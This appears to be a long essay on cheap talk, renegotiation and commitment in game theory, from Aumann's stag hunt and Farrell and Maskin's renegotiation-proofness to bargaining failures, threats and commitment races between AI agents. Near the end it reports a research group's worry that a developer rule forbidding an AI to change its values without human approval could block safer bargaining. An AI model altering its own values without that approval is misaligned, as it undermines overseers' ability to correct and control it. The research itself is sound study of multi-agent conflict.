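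Crawford also objects that Aumann limits the hunters to a fixed list of messages. In a real conversation, Artemis could say that she knows stag is risky for both of them, explain why she thinks it is worth the risk, and ask Calliope to join her. This might well reassure Calliope. But a hare hunter could make the same speech. A richer language therefore overcomes Aumann's objection only if such a speech is harder to fake than a single word, or changes what the speaker herself wants to do.

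### What could make Calliope believe the message

Farrell and Rabin acknowledge "the force of Aumann's argument" but still suspect that talk would help the hunters considerably. This suspicion goes further than their own theory. They argue that players will believe messages that are both self-committing and self-signalling, like Susan's announcement of which restaurant she is going to, but "stag" is self-committing and not self-signalling.

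Farrell and Rabin use the cartel to argue that such messages still have some effect. Antitrust law discourages competitors from talking about prices, and Farrell and Rabin think that experiments and common sense support the law. The comparison is suggestive, but the hunters already know what the good agreement is, while firms have more to settle than whether to trust each other. Crawford argues that talk is essential to collusion when a good agreement requires choices that are not obvious or an unusual division of the profits. So the law could be right to worry about such talk even if the talk did nothing to make promises more credible.

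In Farrell and Rabin's account, people start from the ordinary meaning of what they hear and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. That doesn't help Calliope interpret "stag", because Artemis would want her to believe it whether she planned to hunt stag or hare. A formal treatment of literal meaning by the economist Pei-yu Lo, which Schlag and Vida cite, does not select the stag equilibrium in Aumann's game either. But Farrell and Rabin also observe that people lie less than game theory suggests they should. If enough hare hunters say "hare", hearing "stag" is evidence that the speaker will hunt stag.

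Even a mild aversion to lying could make the announcement credible. With Aumann's payoffs, a hare hunter gains at most one point by deceiving Calliope, so if lying bothered the hunter by more than that, she would tell the truth and "stag" would be self-signalling. Charness cites work by Hurkens on games in which sending a message can lower the sender's payoff, however slightly. With one speaker, and a stricter standard of stability than Nash equilibrium, the speaker always gets her preferred outcome. Charness infers that even a slight discomfort at lying would lead the hunters to the stag. Blume, whom he also cites, finds that one-way talk can be effective even when messages don't lower payoffs, but only if the better equilibrium is not risk-dominated. In the 9/8/7/0 game, the better equilibrium is risk-dominated.

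## The objection that renegotiation removes the threats behind cooperation

Suppose that Artemis and Calliope believe each other's announcements, despite Aumann's objection, and agree to move to another equilibrium whenever it would be better for both. This ability lets them coordinate on hunting the stag in a single stag hunt, but it may undermine their cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Players usually deter cheating there by threatening a long spell of mutual defection. After one of them cheats, though, Artemis and Calliope can agree to call off that punishment because ending it would be better for both.

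Farrell and Maskin study the problem with these payoffs:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Defecting earns one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. The minimax payoff is 0, because a player who always defects never gets less.

### Why permanent punishment fails

Under the plan to cooperate until someone defects and then defect forever, a cheater averages 3(1 − δ) with these payoffs. This is no more than the 2 from cooperation if δ is at least 1/3. The plan therefore works for players who are at least that patient and cannot renegotiate.

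If they can talk after Artemis has cheated, the plan fails. Both prefer 2 a round to 0, so Calliope agrees to overlook the cheating. Artemis knows this in advance, so she can cheat without being punished.

Farrell and Maskin think it inconsistent to support cooperation with the threat of permanent mutual defection. Players who believe they can sustain cooperation will not give it up for good just because one of them cheated once. If they don't believe they can sustain it, the threat is credible, but there is no cooperation for it to protect.

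The objection implies, oddly, that players may benefit from being unable to talk. Farrell and Rabin took laws against price discussions as a sign that talk helps firms collude. McCutcheon (1997), in *Do Meetings in Smoke-Filled Rooms Facilitate Collusion?*, argues that the Sherman Act, the American law that prohibits such discussions, may itself help them collude. A modest penalty for meeting need not stop firms from meeting once to set up a cartel, but it could stop them from meeting again to renegotiate each time someone cheats. The experimental evidence does not clearly support this argument. Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, found that the chance to renegotiate helped people collude in the laboratory.

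In 1983, Farrell conjectured that renegotiation would eliminate every equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma except those in which both players defect in every round.

### Punishments that the punisher enjoys

Farrell's conjecture was wrong. Mutual defection is a poor punishment because it hurts the victim as much as the cheater, but the players can choose a different one. Suppose they agree that if Artemis cheats, she must cooperate for one round while Calliope defects, and then both go back to cooperating. If Artemis defects in that round, her punishment starts again in the next. If Calliope cheats, the roles are reversed.

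If Artemis cheats, she gains one point in that round, getting 3 instead of 2, but loses three points in the next, getting −1 instead of 2. She weights that loss by δ, so cheating does not benefit her overall if 3δ ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1/3.

She also has to be willing to do the penance. If she refuses, she gets 0 instead of −1, a gain of one point. But she then has to do the penance in the next round, so she gets −1 there instead of 2 and again loses three points. She accepts the penance if δ is at least 1/3, the same condition as before. Calliope is willing to do her part because defecting against a cooperator earns her 3, the highest payoff in the game.

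When the penance is about to begin, the players can expect these average payoffs from the rest of the game:

Artemis: −1(1 − δ) + 2δ = 3δ − 1

Calliope: 3(1 − δ) + 2δ = 3 − δ

If δ is 1/2, Artemis expects 0.5 and Calliope expects 2.5. Artemis would like to renegotiate, because going straight back to cooperation would give her 2. Calliope refuses, because it would also give her 2, which is less than the 2.5 she gets by insisting on the penance.

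The threshold of 1/3 is the same as for permanent defection, and no other plan can sustain constant cooperation with less patient players. Even the harshest punishment leaves a cheater with at least 0 in each later round, so cheating always yields at least 3(1 − δ). In this game, then, the freedom to renegotiate doesn't make constant cooperation harder to sustain.

The refusal depends on the players being unable to pay each other. Suppose Artemis could offer Calliope 1.5 points to skip the penance. Artemis would get 0.5 in that round instead of −1, and Calliope would get 3.5 instead of 3, so they would make the deal. But a cheater who expected to lose 1.5 points would be deterred only if δ were at least 2/3. Players who can make payments would do better to agree on a fine of three points from the start, because then no other deal is better for both.

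The players must also agree about who cheated, since each would rather receive a penance than do one. Farrell and Maskin assume that both players can see everything that has happened. They still need a rule for when both cheat in the same round, and they simply punish player 2.

Eric van Damme refuted Farrell's conjecture in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1986). He showed that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each at least the minimax payoff, using punishments that always benefit the punisher. A review of the version published in 1989 calls the conjecture "spectacularly wrong". Farrell and Maskin accepted the correction in a reply to van Damme, *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* (1989), and said they had independently found a more general result. They confirmed that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma survives renegotiation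 for exactly the discount factors at which it is subgame-perfect.

### Which agreements survive renegotiation

The plan with permanent punishment fails Farrell and Maskin's test of weak renegotiation-proofness, which requires that the players never both prefer one continuation of a subgame-perfect equilibrium to another. Both prefer the continuation before anyone has cheated, worth 2 to each, to the one afterwards, worth 0 to each. The penance plan passes because, with δ at 1/2, each continuation is worth either 2 to each player or 0.5 to the one doing penance and 2.5 to the other, so the players never both prefer one to another.

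Under weak renegotiation-proofness, history can determine who does penance, but it cannot keep the players in a continuation when the plan contains another that both prefer. Farrell and Maskin point out that ignoring past cheating altogether, on the grounds that the game ahead is unchanged, would rule out every threat, and with it any cooperation based on repetition. Agents that disregard how a situation came about, like those Kokotajlo worried about in 2019, would be unable to sustain even the penance plan.

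Farrell and Maskin's main theorem describes the payoffs that patient players can sustain in this way. Let *v*₁ and *v*₂ be the average payoffs the players want, each above the minimax payoff. For any pair of actions *a*, let *g*ᵢ(*a*) be player *i*'s payoff, and let *c*ᵢ(*a*) be the most that player *i* could get by responding as well as possible to the other player's action in *a*. The players need one pair of actions, *a*¹, for punishing player 1, and another, *a*², for punishing player 2, such that

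*c*₁(*a*¹) < *v*₁ and *g*₂(*a*¹) ≥ *v*₂,

*c*₂(*a*²) < *v*₂ and *g*₁(*a*²) ≥ *v*₁.

The conditions on the left ensure that a punishment hurts the cheater even if the cheater resists. Those on the right ensure that the punisher does at least as well as in normal play and so has no reason to cancel the punishment. If such actions exist, the players can sustain *v*₁ and *v*₂ when δ is close enough to 1. Conversely, any payoffs that they can sustain at some δ meet these conditions, except that *c*ᵢ(*aⁱ*) may equal *v*ᵢ.

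In the prisoner's dilemma, player 1 does penance by cooperating while player 2 defects. Player 1 could get only 0 by resisting. Player 2 gets 3, which is more than player 2 could get from any agreement that leaves player 1 above 0. The same kind of penance therefore supports every agreement that gives both players more than 0, though some agreements need a longer one. The penance must be long enough that a player earns less from one round of cheating followed by penance than from the same number of rounds of normal play. One round of penance is enough for mutual cooperation, because 3 − 1 is less than 4. A player who averages only 0.5 under a lopsided agreement needs two rounds, because 3 − 1 is more than 1 but 3 − 2 is less than 1.5.

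In most games, no punishment is this pleasant for the punisher. Farrell and Maskin show this with a Cournot duopoly, in which two firms try to keep prices up by limiting how much they produce. The price is 2 minus total output and there are no production costs, so the firms can earn at most 1 between them, by producing 1 in total. Without renegotiation, patient firms can sustain any division of this profit that leaves both with something, but with renegotiation each firm must get more than 1/9 of it.

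Firm 2 punishes firm 1 by flooding the market, but the punishment is limited because raising output above 1 also reduces firm 2's own profit. Suppose firm 2 normally earns 8/9. It can produce up to 4/3 before its profit falls below that, but even then firm 1 can earn 1/9 by resisting. The punishment therefore doesn't hurt firm 1 if it normally earns 1/9 or less. A harsher punishment would hurt firm 2 as well, so both firms would rather call it off.

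In a Bertrand duopoly, the firms set prices and the one with the lower price gets all the customers. Each firm then needs about 0.318 of the profit. Firm 2 cannot punish firm 1 by charging a fixed price that earns a profit, because firm 1 could charge slightly less and take nearly all of that profit. Firm 2 has to choose its price at random, so that firm 1 does not know what to undercut. If the firms cannot use random punishments, the only outcome that survives is zero profit for both. Andersson and Wengström (2007), in *A note on renegotiation in repeated Bertrand duopolies*, found that this result depends on the firms being able to choose any price. If prices come in discrete steps, renegotiation eliminates no relevant outcome. Even with continuous choices, patient firms in both duopolies can still split the full profit equally.

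Renegotiation does more damage when one player depends on the other for advice. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (Kivinen and Kuzmics, 2025) studies an expert who repeatedly advises a decision-maker with somewhat different interests, like an official advising a minister. Under one plan, the minister trusts the official until he catches her lying, then ignores her forever. But ignoring her leads to a babbling equilibrium, which is bad for both, so they would renegotiate.

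Penance cannot fully fix the plan here. The minister does best when he gets honest advice and uses it entirely for his own ends. To punish the official without loss to himself, he would have to do just as well during the punishment, which is possible only if he keeps believing her and acting on her advice. But then she can gain by lying, so this does not punish her. Kivinen and Kuzmics prove that, however patient the players are, the minister's payoff stays below his best by at least some fixed amount. He has to compromise, for example by sometimes giving the official part of what she wants in return for the truth.

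Farrell and Maskin also found that renegotiation destroys cooperation completely in a version of stone-paper-scissors where the winner gets 1 and a player who loses or ties gets 0. Players who choose at random get 1/3 each on average. They could get about 1/2 each by taking turns to win, but they have no suitable way to punish a cheater. By playing whatever beats the opponent's most likely choice, a cheater can always get at least as much as the punisher. Any punishment that holds the cheater below 1/2 therefore holds the punisher below 1/2 too.

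Renegotiation rules out efficient cooperation between two patient players only in exceptional games. *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Evans and Maskin, 1989) proved that a generic two-player game with finitely many actions has an efficient, weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium if the players are patient enough. "Generic" means that games with such an equilibrium still have one after any small enough change in payoffs, and that any game without one can be given one by changing the payoffs very slightly. The efficient agreement may be unfair, and how patient the players must be depends on the game.

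Thirty years later, Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found a mistake in the proof of Farrell and Maskin's main theorem. If no single pair of actions produces a given pair of average payoffs, the players have to reach it by changing actions over time, without ever facing a stretch of play that both would rather skip. Farrell and Maskin thought that players could always do this by randomising independently. Günther (2017), in *A Note on "Renegotiation in Repeated Games"*, gives a counterexample in which one combination of actions gives both players 2, another gives the first player 4 and the second nothing, and the other two give both players nothing. Averages of 2.5 for the first player and 1 for the second are feasible, but players who randomise independently sometimes end up with nothing, and they cannot produce the mixture that the proof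 requires.

Günther at first believed the theorem was still true as stated and offered a new proof. The 2019 article instead slightly strengthens its conditions. Kivinen and Kuzmics explain that at least one punisher must now do better than in normal play, whereas before it was enough for both to do exactly as well. This doesn't affect cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because a single pair of actions yields 2 each and a punisher gets 3. Evans and Maskin's proof uses the original conditions, so it needs a further argument for any case where neither punisher gains.

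All these results are for two players. Farrell and Maskin could extend the mathematics to larger groups but doubted that their definitions would still be appropriate, because some members of a group might renegotiate without the others.

### Bad equilibria that pass the same test

Suppose that Artemis and Calliope defect in every round, whatever has happened before. This subgame-perfect equilibrium is also weakly renegotiation-proof, because it prescribes the same thing after every history, and so has no better continuation for them to switch to. With δ at 1/2, the three plans compare as follows:

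| Plan | Average payoffs from the start | Average payoffs after Artemis cheats (Artemis, Calliope) | Weakly renegotiation-proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, with permanent defection as the punishment | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | No |
| Cooperate, with one round of penance as the punishment | 2, 2 | 0.5, 2.5 | Yes |
| Always defect | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Yes |

The same is true of two hunters who go after hares in every round, even though hunting stag in every round is also an equilibrium. Any equilibrium of a single round passes the test if the players repeat it whatever happened in earlier rounds. Evans and Maskin note that such an equilibrium passes even when repeating a different single-round equilibrium would be better for both players.

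This happens because the test compares the parts of a plan only with each other. Players who always defect never consider the penance plan, because nothing in their own plan leads to it. Ray regards this as a conceptual weakness. Farrell and Maskin present the test as necessary for surviving renegotiation but possibly not sufficient. They also define a stronger test that compares different plans, but in some games no equilibrium passes it.

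An optimist therefore can't cite weak renegotiation-proofness as evidence that talk gets players out of bad equilibria. Evans and Maskin's theorem shows that a good agreement usually exists and could last, but not that players who start in a worse equilibrium will adopt it.

To adopt it, they would have to trust each other's announcements, so Aumann's objection applies again. Suppose Artemis and Calliope have always defected, and Artemis proposes that they start cooperating under the penance plan. If she means it and Calliope agrees, both get 2 in every round. But Artemis would make the same proposal if she secretly intended to keep defecting, because she would get 3 in the first round if Calliope believed her. Farrell and Rabin's remedy for cartels was a punishment sufficiently worse than the original competition. No such punishment exists in this game, because Artemis can always refuse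 to do penance and get 0, which is what she was getting before the proposal.

The proposal could still work if Calliope is willing to risk one point to find out whether Artemis means it. If Artemis defects, Calliope gets −1 instead of 0 for one round and can then go back to defecting. If Artemis cooperates, they can go on getting 2 each. Suppose δ is 1/2 and Calliope thinks Artemis will keep to the plan with probability *p* and otherwise defect forever. Accepting and cooperating for one round gives Calliope an average of 2*p* − ½(1 − *p*), which is more than 0 if *p* is greater than 1/5. She might do even better by accepting and then cheating at once, so she also needs a reason to keep her side of the agreement.

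Calliope would have less reason to accept the proposal if she could gain by rejecting it. *Contestable Norms* (Safronov and Strulovici, 2018) shows that an inefficient norm can persist, even among patient players who can freely propose changes, if rejecting a proposal leaves the proposer worse off and the player who rejected it better off.

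## The objection that talk does not settle which good outcome to choose

Artemis and Calliope both want the stag, so all they need is a reason to trust each other. Now put them in cars, heading straight at each other on a narrow road. Each can swerve, or dare the other to. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give this game, known as Chicken, the following payoffs:

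| | Dare | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| **Dare** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| **Swerve** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

Artemis daring while Calliope swerves is an equilibrium, and so is the reverse. Both want to avoid a crash, but each wants the other to swerve.

Anthony DiGiovanni, who studies conflict between AI systems, thinks people who expect capable agents to cooperate are often picturing a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. DiGiovanni calls these collective action problems, because the agents agree on an outcome they would all prefer and only need a way to reach it. Chicken is a bargaining problem, in which the agents hold out for different outcomes. Greater capability should help with collective action, since it gives agents better tools for reaching a shared goal. It may not help in a bargaining problem, because the obstacle is the other agent, who may have become more capable too.

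Being surer that the other player will cooperate gives a hunter more reason to hunt stag, but it gives a driver more reason to dare. If Artemis thinks that Calliope will swerve with probability *p*, daring yields 5*p* − 9(1 − *p*) and swerving yields 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so she should dare if *p* is more than 5/6. If each driver is 90 per cent sure that the other will swerve, both dare and they crash.

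Talking may not help. If Artemis says "I will dare" and Calliope believes it, Calliope will swerve and Artemis will then want to dare, so the message is self-committing. But Calliope can say the same thing at the same moment. The message is also not self-signalling, since a driver who secretly plans to swerve still wants the other to swerve, which raises the first driver's payoff from 1 to 3. Rabin's result on long conversations would guarantee each driver at least 1, but only if the two are in equilibrium, and they are not in equilibrium if both dare.

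The two drivers could agree to toss a coin for who swerves, which is worth 3 to each on average. Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out that whether this is an improvement depends on what each driver expects to happen otherwise. A driver who plans to dare, and is more than 6/7 sure that the other will swerve, expects more than 3 from daring and so rejects the coin toss. A less confident driver has a reason to pretend to be that sure.

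### What conditional commitments can do

DiGiovanni grants that capable agents can probably solve collective action problems by committing conditionally. A hunter could commit to hunting stag if and only if the other hunter makes the same commitment. Then neither risks hunting stag alone.

Computer programs that can read each other's code offer a simple way to do this. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, describe a program for the prisoner's dilemma that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. But programs from different developers will rarely be identical. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, removed the need for identical code by using proof-searching programs of the kind that LaVictoire and colleagues studied. Conitzer and Oesterheld also describe a program that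 needs no proofs. It cooperates outright with 1 per cent probability, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what the opponent does. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one simulation cooperates outright and each program above it copies that move.

DiGiovanni notes that agents can use such programs without adopting timeless decision theory or anything similar, because each program affects the other causally, by being read. But the programs are much more than cheap talk, because they work only if each agent can verify the other's code.

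Conditional commitments also enlarge the set of possible agreements, which gives agents more to disagree about and can turn even the prisoner's dilemma into a bargaining problem. *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gives an example in which two agents who can read each other's code play four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. In each round, mutual cooperation gives both agents 3 points, mutual defection gives both 2, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets nothing. Cooperating in all four rounds would give them 12 each. But the other agent will cooperate in only three rounds, and only if you cooperate in all four. If you accept, you get 9 points and it gets 14. If you refuse, you both defect throughout and get 8 each. Accepting gains you a point, yet Yudkowsky thinks it obvious that you should refuse, since otherwise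 every agent who can read your code will offer you the same deal.

### When two sound strategies collide

Jesse Clifton uses a repeated game of Chicken with unequal payoffs to show what can go wrong. If player 1 gives way, player 1 gets −1.5 and player 2 gets 2. If player 2 gives way, player 1 gets 5 and player 2 gets −1. If neither gives way, each does worse than they would have by giving way.

The players might take turns giving way, which gives player 1 an average of 1.75 and player 2 an average of 0.5. Or they might aim for equal payoffs of about 0.9 each, which requires player 1 to give way twelve times for every seven times player 2 does. Player 2 might claim even more, on the grounds that it can hurt player 1 more than player 1 can hurt it. Patient players can sustain any of these arrangements by threatening to punish whoever departs from it.

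Suppose one developer trains player 1 to take turns, and another trains player 2 to equalise payoffs by having player 1 give way for the first twelve rounds. In round one player 1 gives way, as both plans require. In round two each player expects the other to give way, and they collide. Each concludes that the other has cheated. The punishment in both plans is to stop giving way, so they keep colliding for as long as the punishments last. Either plan would have been an equilibrium if both players had followed it.

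Neither developer would have noticed a problem by testing its agents against others of the same kind. Conitzer and Oesterheld similarly worry that each agent will pick an equilibrium slightly better for itself, and that the resulting combination will be neither an equilibrium nor a good outcome. Clifton proposes that developers agree on a plan before they deploy anything. One reader objected that developers who could coordinate that closely might as well build a single agent. Clifton answers that they could agree on less, such as only a bargaining procedure for the highest-stakes encounters. They would still have to settle what counts as fair, but they could do it before any agent had started punishing another.

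### Private information

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) ask how rational agents could end up in conflict when another outcome would have been better for all of them. One of their answers is that the agents know things about themselves that they cannot or will not prove.

Suppose that countries A and B dispute territory worth 100, and that a war would cost each of them 10. If B is weak, A would win with probability 0.9, and if B is strong, with probability 0.5. A strong B expects 50 − 10 = 40 from a war, so it will give up at most 60. A weak B expects nothing from a war, so it will give up practically everything. If A demands 60, it gets 60 either way. If A demands everything, it gets about 100 from a weak B but has to fight a strong one, which leaves A with 40 on average. When the probability that B is weak is *r*, the larger demand is worth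 100*r* + 40(1 − *r*), which is more than 60 if *r* is above 1/3. A then does better on average by demanding everything, and there is a war whenever B turns out to be strong, although both would have been better off if A had taken 55 and B 45.

Cheap talk cannot prevent this war, because a weak B would also say that it was strong. B would have to show A its forces, and that might reveal where to attack them. Clifton and colleagues suggest that AI systems could make copies of themselves, let the copies inspect each other, and have them report back only what the two sides need to reach a deal. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton study agents who reveal information only if the other side commits to an agreement. An efficient equilibrium always exists when agents can do this.

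AI systems might become able to start destructive conflicts well before they can make themselves transparent. Building a more transparent successor might take so long that a rival gets ahead. If an agent's willingness to fight depends on many factors at once, the only way to check it may be to run simulations of the agent that take a lot of computation.

Agents can also fight because they misjudge each other's estimates. Clifton considers a threat that may be a bluff. Suppose the target loses 3 if it gives in and 10 if the threat is carried out. It should then give in only if it thinks the threat is more than 30 per cent likely to be real. The target puts the chance at 20 per cent, but the threatener believes that the target puts it at 50. The threatener commits to the threat, expecting the target to give in. The target refuses, and both get the worst possible outcome. If they had shared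 an estimate of 50 per cent, the target would have given in, and if they had shared one of 20 per cent, the threatener would not have made the commitment. They cannot fix this by telling each other their estimates and averaging them, because the target gains by understating its own.

### Commitment races

In Chicken, a driver who visibly throws away her steering wheel wins, because the other driver then has to swerve. Each driver therefore wants to do it first, and if both do it at once, they crash. Kokotajlo calls this a commitment race. Being first depends less on clock time than on what each side knows. An agent that learns of a demand before settling its own has an incentive to give in, so agents gain by committing before they have thought much about each other.

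In an April 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing conflict between AI systems, describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of some resource. If it takes time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either finds out. They could instead promise to back down if the demands proved incompatible. But each may leave out such a promise, reasoning that the other would exploit it by demanding more.

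This can happen even if neither agent is greedy. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to resist bullies but disagree about what bullying is. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Suppose that either side could gain up to 10, and that each unit the first gains reduces the second's gain by half a unit, so that if the first gets *x*, the second can get 10 − *x*/2. The Nash solution gives the first side 10 and the second 5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives them about 6.7 each. If each AI favours the rule that suits it, the first demands 10 and the second about 6.7. These demands can't both be met, so each AI concludes that the other is a bully it has resolved to resist.

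In Chicken, a driver can wear a blindfold to protect herself against an opponent who throws out the steering wheel, since a commitment she cannot see cannot influence her. But if both drivers wear blindfolds, they are playing Chicken again without information. DiGiovanni makes the same point about "updateless" agents, which follow whatever policy they would have wanted to adopt before they learned about the other side. Such an agent can avoid a foolish early commitment because it can think the matter through later, using everything it has learned since. But two of them would ignore each other's demands to avoid losing bargaining power, and could still crash.

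Clifton and colleagues therefore treat incompatible commitments as a separate cause of conflict, one that remains even when agents can prove everything about themselves and make perfectly binding commitments. They add that the ability to make somewhat more credible commitments could make matters worse by encouraging agents to commit to threats more often.

### Yudkowsky's rule for unfair offers

Yudkowsky thinks only agents who act in some sense "like idiots" get caught in commitment races. He would accept an unfair demand sometimes, but just rarely enough that the other agent does not gain by making it.

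Suppose two agents have 10 to divide, and you consider 5 each to be fair. The other agent demands 6, and says that otherwise neither of you will get anything. If you always refuse, you get nothing. If you always accept, you get 4, but you have taught everyone to demand 6 from you. Yudkowsky would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other agent then averages slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = 5, so it would have done better to ask for 5. You average about 3.3, which is less than your fair share but better than nothing. In general, you accept a demand for *d*, where *d* is more than 5, with a probability just under 5/*d*:

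| Demand | You accept with probability just under | The other agent averages just under | You average about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5/6 | 5 | 3.3 |
| 8 | 5/8 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 9 | 5/9 | 5 | 0.6 |

This rule works regardless of the order of events, so an agent that locked in its demand for 6 long before meeting you still averages less than 5. The rule is also gentler than a flat refusal towards someone who honestly believes that 6 is fair, because you both still make the deal about five times out of six.

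Yudkowsky's 2013 post has a version without dice. Suppose you think a division of 12 each is fair, while the other agent thinks it should be 11 for you and 13 for itself. If you accept 11 and 13, you reward the other agent for its opinion. But you can safely accept 10 for you and 11 for the other agent, because it then gets less than the 12 it would have got by agreeing with you. Each side can prepare a list of such concessions, each worse for the other side than the last, and they settle on an outcome that is on both lists.

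A reader proposed a more generous scheme, in which each side gets what the other considers its fair share. In the example, you would get 11 and the other agent 12, which is better for both than 10 and 11. But each side's opinion then affects only the other's payoff, so an agent loses nothing by being stingy.

Both of Yudkowsky's versions start from a fair division, but he does not explain how to find it. He acknowledged this in 2013 by asking readers to suppose they had a "magical" definition of fairness. This is a serious gap because turn-taking and equal payoffs could both reasonably be called fair in Clifton's game of Chicken.

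DiGiovanni has a different objection, which would apply even if everyone knew what was fair. The rule makes a high demand unprofitable, but that deters the other agent only if it adapts its demands to your rule. You do not adapt your rule to its demands, because you do not want it to exploit you. It may have reasoned the same way and committed to demanding 9 whatever you do.

Such a commitment can even increase an agent's average payoff. Suppose one agent in ten gives in to anything, and the other nine follow Yudkowsky's rule. An agent that demands 9 from everyone averages about 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.4, more than the 5 it would get by being fair. The nine could prevent this by accepting a demand for 9 only about half the time, instead of five times in nine. Yudkowsky anticipated this and wrote that the penalty must be steep enough that a few exploitable agents do not make unfairness worthwhile.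 But the right penalty depends on how many agents give in, and agents with different experience will estimate that number differently.

The rule would work if nearly all capable agents adopted it and agreed on what is fair. DiGiovanni doubts they will. Agents may have to make important commitments before they are especially capable. Two agents may share a decision theory and still differ in how they model the situation or which evidence they notice. And there is no single best way to bargain for them all to discover, because what works depends on whom they expect to meet.

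Another problem with the version that uses lists of concessions is that someone may refuse to take part. If an AI is confident that its opponent will back down, it may prefer to keep the threat of an all-out fight, because the opponent could safely demand more once both knew they would settle in the end.

Fair demands are safer to make than greedy ones because they are acceptable to a wider range of agents, and DiGiovanni still thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict. DiGiovanni and Yudkowsky disagree about whether intelligence guarantees that they will.

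### Whether the problem grows with the agents

Martín Soto, who made the comparison with a Go program playing a copy of itself, uses it as a general reason to doubt the guarantee. We usually expect a superintelligence to manage things that look impossible to us, which Soto thinks is sensible for tasks whose difficulty stays the same as the AI improves. Soto doesn't think reaching an efficient agreement is such a task, because the other side improves too.

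An optimist has to add the assumption that agents get better at coordinating much faster than they get better at exploiting each other, which could well be true. Go is a poor model in one respect, because one player's gain is the other's loss, whereas both drivers in Chicken gain from any invention that prevents crashes. Soto's argument removes a reason for confidence, but it does not show that more capable agents would coordinate worse.

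### Safe Pareto improvements

Safe Pareto improvements have recently been proposed as a way to limit the damage from failed bargaining without deciding who should get what. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever strategies they would have used without it.

Making only the crash in Chicken less harmful would lead both drivers to dare more often. If the payoff from a crash rose from −9 to −2 and nothing else changed, a driver would do better to dare whenever the other was more than 3/5 likely to swerve, rather than more than 5/6. All the outcomes have to improve together, so that the drivers' incentives stay the same.

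Sauerberg and Oesterheld do this for a version of Chicken in which the second driver has an extra option, to concede. Conceding gives the first driver 8 and the second nothing, whatever the first driver does. The second driver would never choose it, because swerving is always better for her. But 8 is more than the two can get between them in any other way, so they could both gain if the first driver shared it. Before playing, they sign a binding agreement. Each will write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and what they write will determine what they do and who pays whom. The payoffs become:

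| | Writes "dare" | Writes "swerve" |
|---|---|---|
| **Writes "dare"** | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| **Writes "swerve"** | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

For example, if the first driver writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes and the first gives her 3 of the 8. If both write "dare", they hold a lottery in which they crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve.

Every payoff in the new table is half the old one plus 2.5, so daring is still better than swerving only if the other driver is more than 5/6 likely to swerve. Two drivers who would have dared before have the same reason to dare now, but they each get −2 instead of −9. The agreement gives consequences to words that would otherwise be cheap talk. No payoff has fallen, so the drivers can sign it without agreeing on who would have won.

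This works only if the drivers play the new game as they would have played the old one. That assumption is natural for agents who reason from payoffs, but less safe for agents who follow rules of thumb. The drivers must also have something left to gain. In ordinary Chicken, without the option to concede, every outcome except the crash already gives the drivers the maximum total of 6, so improving one of those outcomes for one driver would make it worse for the other. Improving only the crash would change the incentives. Sauerberg and Oesterheld solve this by adding an outsider, who buys a contract that pays according to what the drivers write. Safe improvements then exist in essentially every game where the players' total payoff can vary.

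The drivers also need some way to enforce the agreement. In an earlier paper, *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), Sauerberg and Oesterheld considered only commitments that others can check afterwards from what the players did, so that courts or a concern for reputation could enforce them. Agents who can only talk cannot use any of these schemes.

Another proposal is to give an AI agent a surrogate goal, meaning a harmless event that it tries to prevent as hard as it tries to prevent real damage to its owner. Clifton and colleagues give the example of someone threatening to simulate clouds. If the agent is as likely to give in to that threat as to a threat of real damage, a blackmailer loses nothing by making the harmless one. If the agent then refuses, nobody gets hurt. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) notes that the blackmailer has to trust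 that the agent cares about the surrogate. Otherwise the blackmailer will go back to threatening real damage.

The Center on Long-Term Risk also describes "renegotiation programs". Each agent first bargains as it otherwise would. If this leads to conflict and both agents have renegotiation programs, each proposes a less destructive outcome, and they accept it if their proposals match. As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the prospect of renegotiating can change what agents do beforehand. An agent that expects a milder conflict may demand more, so others will want to take part only if this does not encourage higher demands.

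The agents may also disagree about which safe improvement to adopt, which gives them a new bargaining problem. The Center cites a 2024 result by DiGiovanni and others that gives conditions under which the agents would all choose the same one, and none would end up worse off than if it had given in completely. The Center is still working out how realistic those conditions are. It expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that they or the people overseeing them could rule the option out by mistake. For instance, a developer might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, which would prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal when no human was available to approve it.

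## Whether deeper reasoning makes announcements credible

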